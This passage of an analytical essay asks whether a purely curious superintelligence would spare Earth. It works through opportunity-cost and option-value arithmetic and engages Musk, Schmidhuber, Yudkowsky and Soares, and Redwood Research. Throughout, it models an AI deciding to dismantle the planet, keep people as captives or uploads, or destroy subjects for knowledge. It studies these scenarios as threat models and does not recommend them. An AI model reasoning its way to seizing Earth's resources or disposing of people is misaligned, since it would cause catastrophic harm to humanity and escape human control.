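Irreducibility does count against crude simulations, because leaving out detail is a kind of shortcut, but how much depends on what the machine wants to know. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some patterns like Wolfram's become predictable if one tries to predict only blocks of squares, not single squares. Something similar may hold for people. A machine might forecast the growth of cities quite well from a simple model but be unable to predict who will be mayor.

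#### Another run is a different history

Even a perfect simulator can't predict what will happen on the real Earth. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. After a year they have grown by a factor of about $10^{55}$, and no scan could be accurate enough to make up for that. The weather affects who stays home on a given evening, and so which children are born. Within a few generations, the simulated Earth would have an entirely different population from the real one.

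Lenski's group ran a small version of this experiment. After citrate-eaters appeared in one flask, the researchers thawed earlier samples from the same population and let them evolve again. The trait reappeared in only a few of the replays, all of which started from generation 20,000 or later. Evidently some earlier mutation, harmless and unnoticed at the time, had made it possible. Although no replay reproduced the original history, the researchers learned from the replays how much that history had depended on luck, which they could not have learned from the original flask alone.

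A machine can learn more about what can happen to a species like ours from a thousand simulated histories than from the real one, but it needs the real one to learn what will happen to us in particular.

The machine has a use for our particular future only if it counts knowledge of individual events, as well as general laws, as learning. Even then, whatever it built out of Earth would have its own particular future, which would be just as irreplaceable as ours, so irreplaceability can't decide the matter. Anyone who argues for sparing Earth also has to show that our future would contain more to learn than the one that would replace it.

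### Whether people would stay interesting

*Saturation* means that a source has less left to teach as the learner comes to understand it. Schmidhuber, who proposed compression progress as a measure of curiosity, expects this to happen when AIs study people. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in our civilization, and will want to understand both completely. He expects them to then lose interest, as anybody does in things he understands, and turn to other AIs as the most interesting sources of information.

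In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber says that future AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization, although only specialist historians among them will care about the details. Those historians would need archives, but they wouldn't obviously need living people, just as historians today can study ancient Rome without living Romans.

Musk takes the opposite view. He told Patel that an AI which eliminated humanity would no longer see how it might evolve, and he evidently expects us to go on producing things worth seeing. A simple formula shows where he and Schmidhuber disagree. Let the machine learn from an intact Earth at the rate

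$$L(t) = a\,e^{-t/\tau} + b,$$

where $t$ is the time since it began to study us. The first term is what it gets by working through what it doesn't yet understand. That starts at $a$ and dies away over a period of about $\tau$. The constant $b$ is what people keep adding that the machine could neither predict nor learn from a substitute. Schmidhuber thinks $b$ is close to zero, while Musk's case depends on its being well above zero.

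Lenski's experiment gives some support to Musk's argument. After 31,500 generations in the same conditions, bacteria did something the researchers hadn't foreseen. Biologists have studied *E. coli* for more than a century and still find it worth studying. But Lenski needed only twelve flasks of bacteria, and a superintelligence that expected people to surprise it occasionally might likewise need only a modest number of them.

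How much an intact Earth would teach also depends on what the observer already knows. Much of what makes recent human history eventful is science and technology, and a superintelligence would already know what people discovered. It could still learn from the parts of culture that aren't a search for facts, such as stories, jokes, fashions, religions and forms of government, and these could well go on changing forever. But a new television series surprises a child more than it surprises a critic who has seen ten thousand of them, and a superintelligence would be like the critic. A new song that fits a familiar pattern adds little to $b$, even if nobody could have guessed the tune. People would add much to $b$ only if they kept inventing new kinds of things.

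Later in the same conversation with Patel, Musk made a remark that is awkward for his own side. He suggested that our world may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it will keep it running only as long as it stays interesting, because "simulations that are not interesting will be terminated." He was partly joking, but he assumed that a powerful observer with a taste for interesting things would shut down whatever bores it.

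Schmidhuber seems closer to the truth about general knowledge, because a machine able to dismantle planets should be able to learn the principles of human behavior in much less time than humans have existed. Musk may still be right that $b$ never reaches zero. Even a small $b$ matters to a machine that cares only about learning, as long as other uses of Earth don't yield more.

### Findings that would favor free people

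If the machine kept wrongly predicting what free people would do, that would be one sign that the substitutes were missing something. If its errors looked random, it would gain nothing by watching further. But if each failure led it to a better theory, and that theory then failed in a new and equally instructive way, it would be learning something from free people that it was not learning from its simulations.

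How learning grows with population matters even more. If the number of new patterns is proportional to the number of people, the machine learns 800,000 times as much from Earth as from a village of 10,000. If it grows only with the logarithm of the population, the machine learns two and a half times as much from Earth, and would do better to run a few separate villages. Human experience doesn't clearly favor either. Big cities produce more patents per head than small towns, but ancient Athens produced lasting philosophy and drama with fewer people than many modern suburbs have.

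A third possibility is that brains are much harder to copy than Bostrom assumed. A simulation of a person might be inaccurate unless it tracked individual molecules. Simulating people would still use less power than keeping them alive on Earth unless the extra computation were enormous. At Landauer's limit, simulating everyone in real time would use as much power as Earth receives in sunlight only if each brain took about $7 \times 10^{27}$ operations a second, more than 70 billion times Bostrom's upper figure. Even then, the machine could keep living captives instead of running the simulation.

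So even if the machine needs living people, perhaps billions of them, that alone doesn't give it a reason to leave them free. It would have to find that its interference spoils the results, as keeping wolves in an enclosure did in Basel, and that it can't correct for this. It would also have to care what people do without interference, rather than what can be done with them.

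## Comparing the two values, with worked numbers

A curious machine gains by sparing Earth only if an intact Earth would teach it more than Earth's matter and sunlight would in their best other use. Write $R$ for all the resources the machine has, $r$ for the part that Earth takes up, and $V(R)$ for the knowledge the machine gets from $R$ when it uses them as well as it can. Write $K$ for the knowledge that an intact Earth would supply and that no scan, captive population or simulation could. The machine should spare Earth only if

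$$K > V(R) - V(R - r).$$

The right-hand side is the opportunity cost of Earth. It is the difference between two totals because a machine with slightly fewer resources would drop its least useful projects and keep its best ones. Similarly, a family that has to save $15 a month cancels a streaming service and keeps paying the rent. Both sides of the rule have to cover the same period and use the machine's own measure of learning.

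### One Sun and a hundred Suns

Suppose the machine needs only energy and could use the Sun's whole output to fill 2.2 billion libraries with discoveries, each library holding a million books. It then settles other stars until it has the output of a hundred Suns. Whether it would now lose less knowledge by giving up Earth's sunlight depends on how knowledge grows with resources.

If returns are constant, $V$ is proportional to $R$, so Earth's sunlight is worth one library, or a million books, even when the machine has a hundred Suns.

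If $V$ grows as the square root of $R$, the machine needs four times the energy to double its discoveries. For a share as small as Earth's, the cost is close to $r$ times the slope of $V$, which is

$$V(R) - V(R - r) \approx \frac{r}{2\sqrt{R}}$$

when $R$ and $r$ are in Suns and knowledge is in units of what one Sun yields. With one Sun, Earth's sunlight is worth half a million books. A hundred times as many Suns makes the square root ten times as large, so the cost falls to 50,000 books.

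If $V$ grows as the logarithm of $R$, each doubling of resources adds the same number of discoveries. Suppose the machine started in a data center that used 330 megawatts. The Sun's output is about 60 doublings above that, so each doubling is worth some 37 million libraries. Earth's sunlight is a tiny fraction of one doubling, worth about 24,000 books. If the machine had a hundred Suns, Earth's sunlight would be worth 240 books.

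| How knowledge grows | Cost of Earth's sunlight with one Sun | Cost with a hundred Suns |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 1,000,000 books | 1,000,000 books |
| As the square root | 500,000 books | 50,000 books |
| As the logarithm | 24,000 books | 240 books |

As a percentage of everything the machine learns, the loss falls about a hundredfold in all three cases. But the number of books lost falls only when returns diminish, so a big enough cosmos would not always protect Earth. Under constant returns, the machine with a hundred Suns loses exactly as many books as before, and people would have to teach it just as much to make up for them.

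All three kinds of growth occur in real research. The search for proton decay has constant returns until physicists find the first decay. When physicists average repeated measurements of a quantity, they need four times as many to halve the error, so their precision grows as the square root of the number of measurements. For a machine that counted bits of information, halving the error would add one bit, so its knowledge would grow as the logarithm of that number.

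A machine with many projects would move its resources to whichever one would gain the most from them, so its long-run returns depend on the project whose returns diminish most slowly. Suppose one project, such as cataloging the pebbles of Mars and then those of other planets, always yields one book for each Earth-sized share of sunlight. Earth's sunlight would then always be worth at least one book to the machine, however many stars it owned. One such project is enough to keep what the machine gives up by sparing Earth from falling to zero, though it may become very small.

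#### A machine that is short of rock

Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that any reasonable curve relating value to sunlight is nearly straight over that share. The same isn't true of matter, because Earth holds half the matter in the rocky planets. If the machine wants to build living worlds in space habitats, it could make about 148 million from the rocky planets with Earth and 73 million without it.

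With constant returns, the machine gives up half of what it could learn from all the worlds together by sparing Earth. With square-root returns, it loses 30 percent. With logarithmic returns, Earth's matter is worth about one doubling out of 27, or 4 percent. To justify sparing Earth in that case, people would have to teach the machine 4 percent of what it could learn from 148 million living worlds, beyond anything it could learn from a substitute. That is a very high bar, even with such steeply diminishing returns.

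A hundred times as much rock from other stars would reduce the loss from sparing Earth twelvefold under the square root and about 140-fold under the logarithm.

### The argument about Jupiter

When Musk started xAI in 2023, people who worry about AI risk discussed his plan online. One wrote that humanity may be more interesting than nothing, but is definitely not the most interesting thing that could be made from the same matter. Another replied that matter is plentiful, with all of Jupiter nearby, and that the machine would more likely run short of ideas for using it.

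The critic is right if returns are constant, meaning the thousandth example teaches the machine as much as the first. If the machine can also make something more instructive than humanity from one Earth mass of material, it will build the first 318 from Jupiter and then want Earth for the 319th.

The reply is right if the machine runs out of ideas before it runs out of matter. Suppose trying each idea takes as much matter as Earth contains, and the machine learns nothing more from an idea once it has tried it. The eight planets together have about 447 times Earth's mass. A machine with a hundred ideas could try them all with less than a third of Jupiter, so it would lose nothing by sparing Earth. A machine with a thousand ideas would run out of planets, so sparing Earth would mean giving up one idea, presumably the least promising of those it had room for.

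If the machine's ideas multiply, Jupiter won't supply it with matter for long. Suppose it has already used one Earth mass of matter and that total doubles every year. It would use up Jupiter in a little over eight years. So the argument for using Jupiter instead of Earth works only if ideas stay scarce, which is a claim about how research works that counting planets can't settle.

The same person worried that a curious AI might find billions of humans boring and decide that a few million were closer to the best number. This worry is about $K$, the value of an intact Earth. If matter were plentiful, the machine would have no reason to remove anybody unless the extra people made the rest less instructive. If matter is scarce, the worry makes sense, because the machine may learn less from the last seven billion people than from using their planet's matter for something else.

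### Bernard Arnault's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the machine with the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. The sunlight that reaches Earth is the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77.18 is of $170 billion. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give you $77.18.

Yudkowsky makes the comparison to answer people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. He grants that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but says that the outcome depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants and very little on his fortune. He adds that even if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, so any particular thing would probably get nothing.

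This is a sound reply to an argument from size alone. A machine with no interest in Earth has $K = 0$, which is less than any positive loss, however small, whether or not returns diminish.

The comparison changes once the machine has some interest in Earth, as a curious machine does. Yudkowsky lists four conditions for selling Arnault a cookie for $77: he has to want one, it has to be worth more than $77 to him, you have to have one, and he must be unable to get it more cheaply elsewhere. If the cookie stands for what people can teach, the curious machine wants it by assumption. People still have to show that their teaching is worth more to the machine than what it would give up by sparing Earth, and that it couldn't give up less and learn the same things from a scan or a village of captives.

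Arnault's fortune now matters too, if he values his last dollars less than his first, as the landlord with four thousand apartments would. But suppose that Arnault, like the machine with constant returns, valued every dollar equally because he had promised them all to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000. The money for the cookie would then save 1/65 of a life however rich he was, and he could reasonably refuse to spend it.

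#### Charity, gratitude and one Earth among many

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. The usual reply was that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, so his donations don't show that the machine would choose to spare Earth.

In another commenter's version of the story, you founded a company that made $77 a year. Arnault took it over and expanded it to make $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people would find this request more sympathetic. A machine that cares only about knowledge would not, because it feels no gratitude and would lose as much by leaving Earth its sunlight as by giving away sunlight it had already collected.

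A third commenter pointed out that humanity needs only one Earth, while Arnault would go broke if he gave $77 to everyone who asked. Someone replied by imagining a future AI, GPT-100, that can't give humans an Earth without all the GPT-99s wanting one too, and then the GPT-98s. A curious machine could turn most of them down, because it would have no reason to provide for an ancestor it couldn't learn from. But the reply is right that Earth has competitors. The Sun's output divides into 2.2 billion shares the size of Earth's, so Earth needs to be among the 2.2 billion best uses for a share.

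#### A fixed share or a fixed sum

A 2025 dispute over the notes from Redwood Research was about the same point. The notes argue that even an AI that cared very slightly about people might keep them alive, because doing so would take such a small fraction of the resources it could eventually reach. A commenter answered that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, he would buy only peaches, rather than buying apples one percent of the time.

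A little algebra shows when each of them is right. Let the machine spend $x$ on Earth and the rest, $R - x$, on everything else. If it values both in proportion to what it spends, it puts everything into whichever yields more, as the commenter does with peaches. If both have logarithmic returns, with weights $a$ and $1 - a$, it maximizes

$$a \ln x + (1 - a)\ln(R - x),$$

and the maximum is at $x = aR$. The machine then spends the fraction $a$ on Earth however rich it becomes. With a weight of one billionth, it spends one billionth. Redwood's idea of slight caring therefore assumes returns that diminish about as fast as a logarithm, or something that works like them.

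The notes' author replied that a superintelligence may well have preferences that don't scale in proportion to the amount of matter. Another commenter thought this very unlikely, because a mind that stopped caring about large quantities in that way would be worse at many other things.

That objection is weaker against a curious machine. Unlike a tenth peach, which is as nourishing as the first, a tenth copy of a book teaches nothing new. The machine's returns could therefore diminish because of what there is to know, even if its preferences had no quirks. We can't infer from this how quickly they would diminish, since a machine that has read one book can usually find another.

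An AI with only a slight interest in something also tends to satisfy that interest in whatever way uses the fewest resources. Redwood Research guesses that keeping everyone only as *uploads*, people whose minds run on computers, might take about a trillionth of the AIs' eventual resources, much less than preserving Earth. An AI willing to give up ten trillionths of its resources would keep the uploads and might well dismantle the planet.

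### The symmetry argument

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares apply Musk's reasoning to symmetry, a goal that sounds less noble than truth. By that reasoning, an AI that cares about symmetry might want to keep humans because they have matching left and right sides and make many car wheels.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued symmetry wouldn't leave humans as they are. It could arrange the atoms in a human body more symmetrically, or turn a city into a factory that made symmetrical objects faster than people do. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, the humans alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical possible, so it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer more symmetrical ones. It would also have no reason to let them walk around, because it could store more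 of them in farms.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to what happened to chickens. Farmers who wanted eggs bred hens that laid faster, then kept them in whatever conditions made the eggs cheapest. Some people press for better treatment, but only because they care about chickens as well as eggs. The two add that cows may fare no better in the end, since companies are trying to make beef without them.

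They say that all of this applies equally to an AI that values truth. They argue that humans won't come anywhere near the maximum on any concrete measure of truth-seeking, and conclude that an AI has to care about us at least a little to keep us alive and well.

#### Does "not the best use" mean "not kept"?

For an AI that maximizes symmetry, the billionth perfect sphere is worth as much as the first because it is just as symmetrical. Once the AI has found the most symmetrical object it can make, it has no reason to use its matter for anything else.

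Knowledge is different because the machine would learn little from a copy of something it already understands. If each subject needs one of the 2.2 billion Earth-sized shares of sunlight, and a second share for the same subject adds nothing, the machine would study the best 2.2 billion subjects. Humanity would keep its place even if it were only the billionth best.

How much humanity would have to teach to keep its place depends on how quickly subjects become less instructive further down the list. In the logarithmic case, the subject ranked $n$ teaches $1/n$ as much as the best one. The last subject on the list then teaches one 2.2-billionth as much as the best, and humanity has to teach more than that. In the square-root case, the subject ranked $n$ teaches $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as the best, so humanity has to teach at least one 47,000th as much. If subjects hardly become less instructive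 down the list, humanity has to be about as instructive as the best subject the machine could find or make.

So if humanity is not the best use, the machine removes us if it can repeat the best use without loss or has enough better subjects. Zvi Mowshowitz's 2026 reply to Musk depends on the second possibility. He asks why the AI would make Musk's identical robots instead of varied ones, and whether it could create something else more interesting than us.

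The machine would need 2.2 billion more interesting things to study before it had reason to take our sunlight. But a superintelligence that can design its own subjects might reach that number quite easily. Twenty yes-or-no choices in the design of a mind give about a million different minds, and 31 choices give roughly two billion. Most of these would probably be too alike to be worth studying separately, and nobody knows how many would be left. A machine that is short of rock would also need far fewer subjects, because Earth alone holds half the rock.

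Mowshowitz also suggests that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Like the emptied solar system, that outcome would appeal to a machine whose goal is to be fully informed, but not to one that values learning.

#### Cheaper ways to keep the same variety

The rest of the symmetry argument still stands even if the machine values variety. A machine that wants humans in its collection would want to keep them using the fewest resources that would suffice. Earth's sunlight could grow food for about 2,200 populations as large as ours, living in habitats, and the machine could give each one a different climate, language or form of government. Even if showing what people are like requires eight billion of them living together, it doesn't require a planet where nearly all the sunlight falls on sea and bare ground.

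An intact Earth would have to offer something that those 2,200 populations couldn't, and the obvious candidate is the only human history the machine didn't design, provided the machine leaves it alone. If the machine already had millions of designed societies, it might learn very little from another 2,200, and a single undesigned one might well be worth more. If it had only a few, the 2,200 would probably be worth more.

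Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a love of truth alone gives a machine no general reason to keep present-day people free. Their argument allows an exception if the machine can learn something from free people on their own planet that it couldn't learn with fewer resources, and if everything else has become dull enough for that to matter. They regard so many lucky assumptions as a fantasy. The combination is demanding, but diminishing returns make part of it more likely than the example of symmetry suggests.

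### How long the machine would go on sparing Earth

The comparison can favor sparing Earth today but not later. Suppose energy is the machine's only constraint and it has constant returns, so that sparing Earth reduces its discoveries by a fraction of $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ each year. Suppose also that an intact Earth at first supplies one percent of all its discoveries, counting only those that no substitute could supply. Under this very generous assumption, Earth initially supplies 22 million times as many discoveries as the machine gives up by sparing it.

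The machine then begins to understand us. Let $T$ be a period that measures how quickly it does so. If what Earth has to teach decays exponentially, the machine stops sparing Earth when

$$0.01\,e^{-t/T} = 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

which gives

$$t = T \ln\!\left(\frac{0.01}{4.5 \times 10^{-10}}\right) \approx 17\,T.$$

Exponential decay fits a finite subject, like a very large jigsaw puzzle. In each period the machine works out the same fraction of what remains, until almost nothing is left.

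Other subjects run out far more slowly. Suppose that after the first period $T$, what Earth teaches falls as $T/t$, so that it is half as much after $2T$ and a tenth as much after $10T$. The machine then stops when

$$0.01 \times \frac{T}{t} = 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or after about 22 million $T$. Under this kind of decay, each doubling of the time spent studying us teaches the machine as much as the doubling before it.

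| If $T$ is | Exponential decay ends sparing after | Decay as $T/t$ ends it after |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 17 months | 1.8 million years |
| Ten years | 170 years | 220 million years |
| A thousand years | 17,000 years | 22 billion years, longer than the Sun will shine |

A third possibility is that what people teach the machine never falls below $b$, the constant Schmidhuber and Musk disagree about. If $b$ is greater than what the machine gives up by sparing Earth, the machine never has a reason to stop sparing it. A $b$ of one discovery in every two billion would be enough.

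If the machine's interest in Earth decays exponentially, its initial level has little effect on how long sparing lasts. Supplying ten percent of the machine's discoveries at first, instead of one percent, would add only 2.3 $T$. Owning more stars doesn't help much either. Under constant returns, owning a hundred Suns doesn't change the absolute loss from sparing Earth, so it adds no time. Under logarithmic returns, it reduces the loss a hundredfold, but that adds only 4.6 $T$. If interest instead decays as $T/t$, the same hundredfold reduction makes sparing last a hundred times as long.

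Astral Codex Ten allows a thousand years before lizard-people win out, which would fit exponential decay with a $T$ of about 60 years. A thousand years would be a long time for a superintelligence to remain puzzled by us, but the planet would still end in about as much time as has passed since the First Crusade.

A machine short of rock may never spare Earth at all. Even under logarithmic returns, Earth's matter was worth 4 percent of what the machine would learn from the living worlds. If people supplied one percent of that learning, they would be worth less than the matter from the first day, and their share would only shrink after that.

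These times assume that the amount the machine learns from people falls steadily. If the learning came in rare bursts, as it did with Lenski's bacteria, the machine would be wrong to stop sparing Earth in the first decade it learned little. It would need to compare what it gives up by sparing Earth with the average of everything it would still learn from people.

### Common mistakes in the comparison

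People on both sides tend to go wrong in a few recognizable ways.

| Mistake | How it shows | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing humanity with something dull | The only alternatives named are rocks, empty planets or identical robots. | Ask what the machine would really do with the same resources. |
| Comparing humanity with the single best thing imaginable | The argument ends as soon as something more interesting turns up. | Ask how many such things there are, and whether the last of them is still better than humanity. |
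| Treating a small share as a small loss | The argument gives a percentage and stops. | Ask what the share would yield, and whether returns diminish. |
| Treating a large quantity as a large loss | The argument gives a huge number of stars or operations and stops. | Ask how much the machine would learn from them. |
| Giving Earth credit for what a copy would supply | The list of treasures includes genomes, fossils and libraries. | Subtract whatever the machine could record and keep. |
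| Treating the machine's interest as permanent | "Humans are fascinating" appears without a date. | Ask how quickly the interest fades and whether it has a floor. |
| Bringing in a second motive | Gratitude, loyalty or a fondness for consciousness appears halfway through. | Take it out and see whether curiosity alone gives the same answer. |

Mistakes about size are the easiest to make because the numbers are so far from everyday life. A commenter on the notes from Redwood Research imagines an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and earns 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, far more than it could earn from the solar system. The commenter concludes that the AI would give up a small fraction of the universe to avoid killing us, for instance by slowing its industrial expansion.

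But eight billion points are worth only eight million stars. If each second of delay puts more than 6,000 stars out of reach, this AI would lose more than it gained by waiting longer than about twenty minutes. In a month, it would lose some 17 billion stars. The error is hard to see because both numbers are a tiny fraction of the stars in the universe.

Another commenter on the notes makes the opposite mistake. He supposes that a kilogram of matter could do $10^{35}$ operations a second, and that keeping one person alive in minimal comfort takes a hundred times the person's weight in matter. Each second of a person's life then occupies matter that could have done about $10^{39}$ operations, which he equates to three billion years of work by all of today's computers. He concludes that this rules out any future for people with physical bodies.

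The machine couldn't power the computers. At Landauer's limit, if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, running $10^{39}$ operations a second on one person's eight tonnes of matter would take more than 16 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Doing the same for eight billion people would take the output of about 60 Suns. Reversible computing could reduce the energy needed, but the machine would still have to find a computation from which it could learn more than it did from the people.

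## Allowing for uncertainty about a loss that cannot be undone

A real machine would have to estimate how much it could still learn from an intact Earth. Underestimating would be the worse mistake, because the machine couldn't restore the planet if it took it apart and then found that it needed it. If it overestimated and kept Earth, it would lose only some time, since it could still take the planet apart later.

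In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land worked out what this difference is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, gave planners a reason to put off a step they can't reverse when they expect to learn more. Arrow and Fisher used the term *quasi-option value* for the extra value of keeping something while one may still learn its worth.

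### Waiting for one period

Suppose the machine's future has two periods. If it converts Earth, putting the planet's matter and sunlight to their best other use, it gains $c$ units of knowledge in each period. If it keeps Earth, it finds out after one period how much it can learn from the planet that it couldn't learn elsewhere with fewer resources. There is a one in ten chance that this amount is $15c$, which the machine then gains in the second period. Otherwise the amount is zero.

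| What the machine decides at the start | Result if Earth is worth $15c$ | Result if Earth is worth nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert Earth at once | $2c$ | $2c$ | $2c$ |
| Keep Earth for both periods, whatever it learns | $15c$ | 0 | $1.5c$ |
| Keep Earth for one period, then choose | $15c$ | $c$ | $2.4c$ |

Earth's expected worth is $1.5c$, less than the $2c$ that the machine gives up by keeping it for good. A machine that had to commit now would therefore convert the planet. But waiting yields more than either commitment, because it lets the machine keep Earth in the one case where it is worth more than $2c$ and convert it in the other nine.

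Write $W$ for what Earth turns out to be worth in the second period. The quasi-option value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(W, c)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[W],\, c) = 2.4c - 1.5c = 0.9c.$$

In the first term the machine chooses after it learns $W$, and in the second it chooses beforehand. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that the difference is never negative. Someone who learns a fact can always ignore it, so learning can't make the best choice worse. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it holds for a machine that only maximizes its expected knowledge.

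The machine still has to weigh the $0.9c$ against what it loses by waiting. Converting Earth at once is worth $0.5c$ more than keeping it for good. By the rule in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), the machine should wait because $0.9c$ is more than $0.5c$, and its net gain is $0.4c$. Economists disagree about whether to call the $0.9c$ or the $0.4c$ the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for the $0.4c$.

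Each amount measures how much better a planner does by taking into account that it will know more later, which a superintelligence would presumably do anyway. Neither is a separate value that defenders of Earth can add to that of the planet's genomes and history.

The option to wait makes it much easier for Earth to survive the first decision. If the chance is one in ten, Earth would have to be worth more than $20c$ to justify keeping it for both periods, but only more than $11c$ to justify keeping it for one.

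A longer future strengthens the case for waiting even more. Suppose the machine has a thousand periods instead of two, and Earth is again worth either nothing or seven and a half times what conversion would yield, which is now $7{,}500c$. The machine still gives up only $c$ by waiting one period. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that Earth is valuable exceeds about one in 6,500, compared with one in 14 for the two-period machine. This is probably the best argument that a patient machine would leave Earth alone at first, since it requires only a small doubt that Earth is dispensable.

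### When the reason to wait runs out

The two-period machine still converts Earth in nine cases out of ten, but one period later than it otherwise would have. Several things could make the conversion happen sooner.

In the example, Earth is worth only what a scan or another substitute would miss. With $15c$ at stake, the two-period machine stops waiting once it is about 93 percent sure that its scan is complete. With a thousand periods ahead, it would need to be about 99.98 percent sure. That confidence is hard to justify when the machine doesn't know what later questions will be, but it could possibly get there if it kept testing its records against the living planet and never found a gap.

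The machine also has no reason to wait if it can already predict what it would learn. If nothing it could observe would settle its uncertainty about Earth's value, waiting adds nothing, and the machine is back to comparing $1.5c$ with $2c$. Waiting is also pointless if no possible discovery would change its decision. For example, if Earth might be worth either nothing or half of $c$, the machine could be very unsure which and still convert the planet today.

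Fast learning makes waiting more attractive but shortens the wait. If the machine needed only a hundredth of a period to find out what Earth was worth, waiting would yield almost $3.3c$, and it would certainly wait. If a period is a century, people would most likely get one more year.

The longer the machine searches without finding anything, the more confident it should be that there is nothing to find. Suppose the machine with a thousand periods has an even chance, in each period of study, of discovering Earth's value if it has any. The chance that Earth is valuable starts at one in ten and falls by about half with each fruitless period. After nine periods it is about one in 4,600, which is too low to justify a tenth period of study, so the machine converts Earth with 991 periods still to go.

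The loss might also be less final than it looks. The OECD chapter says that irreversibility comes in degrees. A forest can grow back on cleared land, though with different ecology, and people may one day recreate extinct species. A superintelligence with good records might build a second Earth, including people who remembered the first. It couldn't recover the years the original would have spent developing, but a mistake about anything else would be less serious.

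Waiting can do irreversible damage too. The OECD chapter notes that a government that delays spending on climate policy keeps its money but lets the planet warm, and that it may be unable to reverse either the spending or the warming. For the machine, the corresponding loss is the galaxies that move out of reach while it waits. It can avoid most of that loss by launching probes while keeping Earth, unless it needs Earth's matter to launch them sooner.

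Economists have few measurements of how much all this matters. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same is probably true here. If the best case for Earth were $5c$ instead of $15c$, waiting would yield only $1.4c$, and the machine would convert the planet at once.

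### Noah's ark and the only known living planet

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, looked at preservation under a limited budget. In Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, Noah's ark is too small for every species, and he needs a rule for choosing the passengers. The rule gives each species a priority

$$R = (D + U)\,\frac{\Delta P}{C},$$

and Noah boards the highest first until the ark is full.

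$D$ is the species' distinctness, which a University of Texas class page (2014) explains as how different the species is from its closest biological relative. $U$ is its usefulness or appeal apart from its distinctness, and Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives cute pandas and useful goats as examples. $\Delta P$ is how much a place on the ark raises the species' chance of survival, and $C$ is the cost of that place.

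Earth does extremely well on distinctness. *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, by Moore, Stokes and colleagues, describes related work in which Weitzman and Andrew Metrick treated a species as distinctive if it was the only member of its genus. Earth is the only known living planet. It also does well on $\Delta P$, because the machine is the main threat to Earth and can remove that threat by leaving it alone. $U$ is harder to estimate. A machine that cares only about knowledge won't value Earth's beauty, but it might value Earth as an aid to research on other subjects, as fruit flies are to research on human genes.

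If life proves common, $D$ falls. If the machine could learn 90 percent of what Earth offers from another living planet, and $U$ is negligible, Earth's priority drops to a tenth of what it was. Among a million living planets, one may be an even closer substitute. People might then account for most of Earth's remaining distinctness, since a galaxy full of bacteria could easily contain no other species that writes novels. If civilizations are also common, people add less to Earth's distinctness.

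The machine can't settle this quickly. Telescopes might find signs of life in distant atmospheres, but a probe sent to a star 50 light-years away couldn't report back for at least a century. If the machine expects the answer to change Earth's rank, it has a reason to wait. On the other hand, the machine may found living worlds of its own in space habitats. The more these resemble Earth, the less distinct Earth becomes, although none of them would have four billion years of undesigned history.

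The cost in Weitzman's formula creates a bigger problem for people living on Earth. Suppose a machine short of rock could house everyone in space habitats that preserved 90 percent of what makes Earth distinctive. The habitats would take one part in 75 million of Earth's mass, so if cost is measured by mass, they would have about 67 million times Earth's priority. The machine would choose them first. Keeping Earth intact would then add only the remaining 10 percent, at almost the full cost. The formula is modeled on Noah's choice of what to save from a flood that he did not expect to stop.

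*Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) points out that the formula treats each species separately, so it suits a gene bank or a zoo better than species living together in the wild. When the paper adds interactions, the ranking of species can reverse. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, it may be better to protect the prey, since that helps the predator too. A machine that picked Earth's most interesting species one at a time could lose whatever depended on the others. This is a reason to preserve working ecosystems, though a large enough habitat might also contain them.

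### Experiments that destroy their subject

Some knowledge can be gained only by damaging what is being studied. In the 1960s, the biologists Daniel Simberloff and E. O. Wilson wanted to know how animals recolonize an empty island, so they had exterminators kill every insect and spider on several tiny mangrove islands off Florida. They could not have learned as much by watching undisturbed islands. A curious machine might likewise want to know how a biosphere responds when its oceans boil, or how much a civilization can lose before it collapses.

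Part of the argument for waiting reverses if the information can come only from developing the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish this kind of learning from learning that can happen while the land stays wild, and they agree with earlier critics that needing to develop the land to learn strengthens the case for some development.

They add that a great deal depends on how much development it takes to get the information. To find out whether there is oil off the California coast, a company has to drill, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. Simberloff and Wilson needed only a handful of Florida islets. A machine could test ecological collapse in a sealed habitat and planetary demolition on Mercury. It would need Earth only for questions about how this planet and its people would respond, and it might answer many of those from smaller experiments too.

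Fisher and Hanemann also argue that people usually learn the benefits of preservation by studying the wild land, such as by testing its plants for medicines, rather than by clearing it. Destroying Earth would likewise be a poor way for the machine to learn about an intact Earth. It could learn what Earth's matter was worth in other uses by first testing similar matter from Mars in those uses.

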